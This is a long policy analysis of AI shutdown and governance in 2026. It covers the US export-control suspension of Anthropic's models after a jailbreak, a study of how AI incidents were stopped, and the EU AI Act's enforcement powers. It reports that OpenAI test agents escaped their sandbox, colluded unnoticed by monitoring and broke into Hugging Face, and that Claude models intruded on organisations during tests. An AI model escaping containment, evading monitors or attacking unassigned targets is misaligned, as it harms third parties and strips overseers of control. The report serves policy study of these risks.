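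At 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including some Anthropic staff. The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

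Anthropic cut off everyone, even though the letter did not bar Americans from using the models. It did so because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Senior officials described the controls as a last resort. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that some also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that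 President Trump had signed ten days earlier.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and had heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, called the jailbreak narrow and said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and several less capable models found them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same.

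Almost all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. The government has published no findings of its own. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate in its order.

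Still, officials had reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. A jailbreak that unlocks little may help somebody find one that unlocks much more, and nobody could have ruled that out in an afternoon. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later.

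R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that reacts this way could shut down an AI company whenever somebody reports a flaw. Anthropic similarly argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new release. Stopping first is easier to defend if the stop is short and a review follows quickly under known rules. Lutnick's letter set no end date and did not explain what Anthropic would have to show.

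### Using export law to stop a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. The Bureau had previously used these "is informed" letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the June 2026 case was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

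The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

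Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it, because the user sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The government could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a company in the United States may give a foreign colleague the compiled version of a program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program an export, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

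Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That argument would cover only dangerous answers. To ban the rest as well, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two, which was the point in dispute. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

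Because the government used export law, the order applied only to foreigners, although officials had wanted both models taken down for everyone. It still cut off all users because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. If the company had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using a model the government considered a threat to national security.

The same missing capacity made the order more harmful. American organisations lost a tool for defending their systems, although the letter did not forbid them to use it. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks, while the company was trying to improve the safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned that a control of this kind might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

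### How access returned

No rule set out what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. The company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

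Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, he said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. The government did not publish the standard it applied. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

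Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval, and they had not reviewed this one. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the action, Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself. The committee's senior Democrat complained that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone (S&P Global, 2026).

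Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this would have given both sides in June specific criteria to argue over. But the companies drafting it would have their own products judged by it, and someone would still have to decide what score justifies stopping a model.

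### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14,409, signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency and other bodies must develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

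One section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. That limit applies only to that section, and a later section preserves every department's existing legal powers. The order therefore did not change whatever power the Commerce Department already had to suspend Fable 5.

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a new family of models, GPT-5.6. It had planned to open them to everyone but, at the government's request, gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to this kind of process as a "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company released the models to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

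Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's formal leverage to voluntary testing agreements from 2024. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. Kessler openly made the connection at the July hearing, saying that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary only in name.

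The threat makes companies more likely to cooperate, but they have little way of knowing in advance what will satisfy officials. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Next Web reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Hiding the tests makes sense because developers could train models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

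A voluntary review may also miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. Officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company while letting its competitor go ahead, and nobody outside would know. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, so suspicion of its motives was hard to avoid. The think tank still accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

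The suspension also worried customers in other countries, because it showed that the US government could cut off a tool they relied on with one letter. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a new model as free from "the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers for similar reasons. An order meant to restrict a hosted model may therefore push some users towards models that no government can withdraw.

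### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez's study compares such stops across a much larger set of cases, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 separately. Perez then resolved differences between their classifications under rules fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

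Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent. Perez counted an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm or the system's use while the harm could still continue. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping centre hit a small child and then continued its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but the harm was already complete, so the incident counts as having no stop.

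Institutions or firms were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began to produce racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Kill switches built into the systems accounted for the other 32 stops, the fewest of any category.

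Perez also asked whether anything could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the necessary technology.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
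|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that do not act independently | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but the courts that heard challenges let it continue, and nobody else had a clear duty to review or suspend it. By contrast, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. A legal order could not have prevented that crash without technology to detect the danger in time.

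The balance reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Thirty cases involved missing technology and five involved missing authority. This seems the most important result for advanced AI, but the sample represents advanced AI poorly. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which are much closer to the systems that worry AI companies today. Perez found only two incidents of any kind in which a system resisted being stopped.

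Of 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop. In another 35, either the authority or the technology to stop the system was missing. In the remaining 47, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, which implies that lack of technology was not the most common reason agentic systems kept running. A new device or law would have made little difference in those 47 cases unless it also changed who was watching and what they were expected to do.

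### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only incidents that people reported. If a company quietly stops a faulty system before it does damage, the case will usually not appear, so the true share of dangerous systems that get stopped is probably higher than 20 per cent. Deepfakes and false information attract attention, which makes them easier to find than failures inside a company.

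The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez recorded whether authority or technology was missing only after settling the disagreements, so there is no agreement figure for that distinction. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

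One coding rule matters more than any of this. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, because the victims had no remedy that worked across borders. Perez also accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might have put many of the same incidents in the technical column. The legal majority would disappear if 190 of the 506 cases moved to that column, and 236 cases involve harm through information alone. Perez reports that the main patterns hold when the analysis includes only incidents on which both models agreed, but that check does not remove the effect of a rule both models were following.

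The finding that organisations stop AI systems far more often than built-in devices do is more secure, because it does not depend on that rule. It describes the systems people have used so far, most of which could not act on their own or act faster than a court.

### Laws that require a stop

Perez also examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. This slightly understates how common such requirements are, because 13 of the 40 are similar American state statutes about companion chatbots. All seven requirements are among the other 27 instruments.

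Most of the seven address narrow problems. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. Two sets of Chinese rules let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control illegal content or protect users of humanlike chatbots. One of South Korea's two laws lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

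Three laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. An older South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Because many agencies can act and none is in charge, it is unclear which would do so in an emergency. Vietnam's law requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but lets the organisation running the system decide when to use it. The European Commission has separate powers over the most general models.

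Agents are also hard to stop because no single party controls everything they use. One company may run the model, another the program that turns its answers into actions, and a third the servers. If the first company stops the model, instructions already issued may still take effect. If someone blocks one of the agent's tools, the agent may find another. Perez found no law that covers the servers, chips or electricity an agent depends on, or that requires the companies involved to coordinate a stop. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, its own defences stopped the intrusion before anybody knew where it came from.

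### Who may order a stop, and when service may resume

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to maintain the ability to shut them down completely, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force during that time.

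Anthropic would prefer that a judge decide whether to suspend a model. In an October letter to California's governor, it proposed that officials should ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company opposes having to build switches that turn off whole models, and favours disabling individual agents or cutting off individual customers. It also circulated a draft federal bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Such a law would have ruled out a letter like Lutnick's.

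A court would protect companies against political pressure better than a cabinet secretary would. But it would need time to hear evidence, a serious drawback if an AI system is already attacking a hospital network. Targeted measures are less disruptive when the company knows which agent or customer is causing the problem. They would help little if the fault lay in the model itself and every copy behaved the same way.

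Perez proposes emergency orders that would extend to cloud companies and others whose equipment an agent uses. Each order would state its reasons, identify the activity to be stopped and expire after a short period unless officials showed that the order was still necessary. It would also have to set conditions for resuming service and name who could certify that the company had met them. None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they would need, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit or conditions for resuming service.

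Under those requirements, the government could still have acted on the Friday evening, but it would have had to explain the threat and specify the tests that Fable 5 must pass. If a judge also had to confirm the order within a few days, officials could act quickly but could not keep a model offline indefinitely. The judge would need advice from experts independent of both the company and the officials who issued the order, because each has reasons to defend its first decision.

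## The EU AI Act and models still being tested

The European Union has a permanent body with many of the powers that American officials improvised in June 2026. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act through its AI Office to demand a developer's records, test its model and order the model off the European market. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

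The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as those above it.

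The Act defines models with systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A developer whose new model passes the threshold but is less capable than the leading models can ask for an exemption. It might get one even if the model is as dangerous as the leading model of a year earlier.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

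The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the AI Office developed with companies and others, sets out specific measures for meeting them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company may show compliance in other ways, but the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

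### From a training plan to a recall

Suppose an American company plans to train a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days and then sell it in Europe. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the company expects to achieve 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run would pass the threshold after about 29 days. The company has to make this estimate before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass it. The company supplies its own figure and describes how it was calculated. It does not need the Commission's permission, so it alone decides whether to start the run.

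The company may argue in its notification that the model will not be among the most advanced. It supplies the evidence, such as forecast test results, and the Commission decides. A company cannot get an exemption by promising good safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a risk that still exists. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

Before release, the company tests the model and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission does not have to approve the release.

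Some months later, the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, warns that the model could help attackers disable power stations. The AI Office asks for the company's test records. If the records are insufficient, the Office can demand access to the model and its source code, and it can conduct or commission the first tests in the process not run by the company.

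The Commission may first hold talks in which the company offers to reduce the risk, and it can make that offer binding and close the case. Otherwise, it can order the company to reduce the risk, but only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The article calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

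The company would have to carry out the order by cutting off European users, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

### The cost to European firms

While the EU was negotiating the Act, the French government argued for lighter rules on models, saying French AI needed them to stay independent. France's leading AI company, Mistral AI, then signed a development deal with Microsoft. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that some members of the European Parliament were furious, and that one politician took the deal as further proof that the EU had been right not to weaken its safety rules for the most capable models.

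The deal embarrassed the French government, but it does not refute the complaint about cost. A large company can spread the expense of lawyers and testing over far more sales than a young one can. A young company can also reach the threshold. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above would cost about $14 million, and Mistral raised €385 million in 2023.

The AI Act imposes the same duties on every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including European firms' American competitors. Smaller firms that build products on other companies' models benefit because the developers must give them documentation. However, an American company can launch at home first and in Europe months later, an option that a European company selling mostly in Europe does not have.

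EU legislators have made some concessions on cost. In May 2026 they agreed on amendments that the European Commission describes as keeping the rules simple and friendly to innovation. Christoph explains that the proposal would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI until as late as December 2027, but not enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents took part in the escape and 700 in the attack.

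Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, shut the agents out and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets but no sign of tampering with public models. The company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it, and announced this on 21 July.

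OpenAI (2026) states that its security team also noticed the unusual activity. But Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank CEP, writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring had performed badly, drawing on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Agents meant to work separately had been cooperating, and OpenAI found out only about two months later, when an unrelated outage led staff to investigate.

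Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later chose to deactivate the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it, though no regulator had ordered it to do so.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from models they control, although giving them trusted access to hosted models in advance might also have solved the problem. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards.

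At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

### The Commission's inquiries

Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also reported an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German website in the spring. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* notes that the Commission's spokesperson did not say when the report arrived.

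In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It had sent questions to more than 30 AI developers, including Chinese ones, about security risks and possible copyright violations, according to Taralej's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. As of 5 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

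### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside the Act, because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. The duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models on the market, so OpenAI had no clear channel to report the intrusion.

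Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption more narrowly in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). It argues that a company puts an AI system into service when its own staff start using it. A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Apollo Research thinks work aimed at improving a product does not qualify. On this view, an unreleased model that helps engineers write the company's software is already subject to the Act if they use the model or its output in the EU.

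This argument is easier to make for a complete AI system than for the model inside it. According to the introduction to the Act, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and sells that system. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines do not clarify the limits of this rule. Apollo Research would extend the rule to systems that a company uses only internally, but a court might not agree.

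Even Apollo Research accepts that the Act does not cover testing before any deployment. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability, which seems closer to that kind of testing than to ordinary use. The narrower reading would therefore help the Commission more with agents that do a company's daily work than with those that attacked Hugging Face.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offers another interpretation. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of placing a model on the market, which requires someone to supply it in the course of business, because OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The interpretation would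 also mean that the duty to prevent an escape begins only after the escape has happened.

People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view, because they require developers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from the start of the main training run. But they apply these duties to models that developers place on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release its prototype.

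The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. If it was on sale in the EU by the time of the attack, the exemption for testing before release would be hard to apply. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the duty to manage its risks would have continued during the test. OpenAI could reply that the test began before the release, or that customers never received the version with reduced safeguards. It could also argue that the intrusion happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the underlying duties were already in force.

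### Restricting development through the market

The Act can influence how a company develops a model that it plans to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while still developing it, and that the duty to assess risk begins with training. But these duties depend on the developer eventually releasing the model.

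Suppose the company in the earlier example carries out two identical training runs, intending to sell one model and use the other only to speed up its own AI research. It must notify the Commission of the first model and manage that model's risks from the start. If the exemption is as broad as Küsters thinks, the company may have no such duties for the second. Yet the second model might be more dangerous, because it would have access to the company's internal systems and there would be no outside users to notice its faults. The company could also decide to sell the second model later, when the chance to oversee its training had passed.

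An order to withdraw or recall a model from the market would not affect one that had never been on sale. The Commission could try to order safety measures inside the company, but it would first have to show that the Act applied.

Companies with European customers may cooperate even when the law may not require it. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission within days of the July incidents becoming known, before its enforcement powers began. A developer that sold nothing in Europe would have much less reason to cooperate.

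Küsters wants the Commission to explain, in the Code of Practice or new guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Legislators can also regulate internal use directly. Apollo Research points out that California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Such rules would give regulators more information about development, but a company could still begin a dangerous training run without permission.

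### How much the threat is worth

Before it starts training a model, a company can find out the Act's main duties, the maximum fine and who enforces it. When the Commission demands information, it must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Anthropic had no comparable explanation when it received Lutnick's letter in June. A permanent office can also keep asking questions after public attention fades.

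Christoph calculates that the fine could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But 3 per cent of annual turnover is only about 11 days' sales, and a company that expected to gain much more from releasing a model before its competitors might accept that cost. The threat of losing access to the European market would be a stronger deterrent, provided the company believed the Commission would carry it out.

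The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will open investigations quickly but take much longer to impose penalties. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, began to apply to those platforms in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a severe order could provoke a trade dispute.

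The AI Office has grown but may still have too few staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 employees. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission announced another 38 people for the Office on 31 July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the two units that supervise AI companies, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

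The EU AI Office may find it harder to recruit experts than to obtain posts for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had recruited specialists from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can help, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

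The Commission's new powers at least make it less dependent on companies' goodwill, because it can now fine a developer that refuses access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in the spring of 2026 the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that a spokesperson said it would ensure access, if needed, once the powers began.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months. A company facing a restriction under Article 93 has less certainty, because the article sets no time limit or conditions for lifting it.

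The Commission also has no independent way to measure a training run. If the company in the example reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10²⁵, its model would appear to fall below the threshold. The AI Office could demand the company's records, but would first need a reason to suspect that the figure was false. It has opened a secure channel for employees to report violations, and for now such a report may be its best chance of discovering the lie.

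## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

Developers need no permission to start a training run in Europe or the United States, so attempts to slow AI development in 2026 began with pledges. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development in case it became necessary. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for delaying when somebody builds AI of a given ability.

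Like Barnett and Scher with their Off Switch, the employees wanted the means to slow AI development to be in place before anyone decided to use them. Their letter did not commit anyone to a slowdown. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI supported the letter as a company and wrote that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

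Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing while the others wait, as in Gan's game between two governments. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July intrusion had forced the company to pause its model training.

### Amodei's September essay

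On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents had cooperated to attack targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

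Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Now that researchers can study such behavior directly, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay sets out a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality.

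The embedded evaluators address a weakness in the employees' letter, which is that a company cannot see whether its competitors have slowed down. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. But none of them said how much to slow down or named a penalty for continuing at full speed, so a company could support pacing without changing anything.

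A joint slowdown might also be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of the problem. Each company could slow down more easily if the others promised to do the same, but they cannot safely exchange such promises without the government's help. Amodei therefore asked for limited exemptions from competition law.

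### Testing the White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and a board committee should receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

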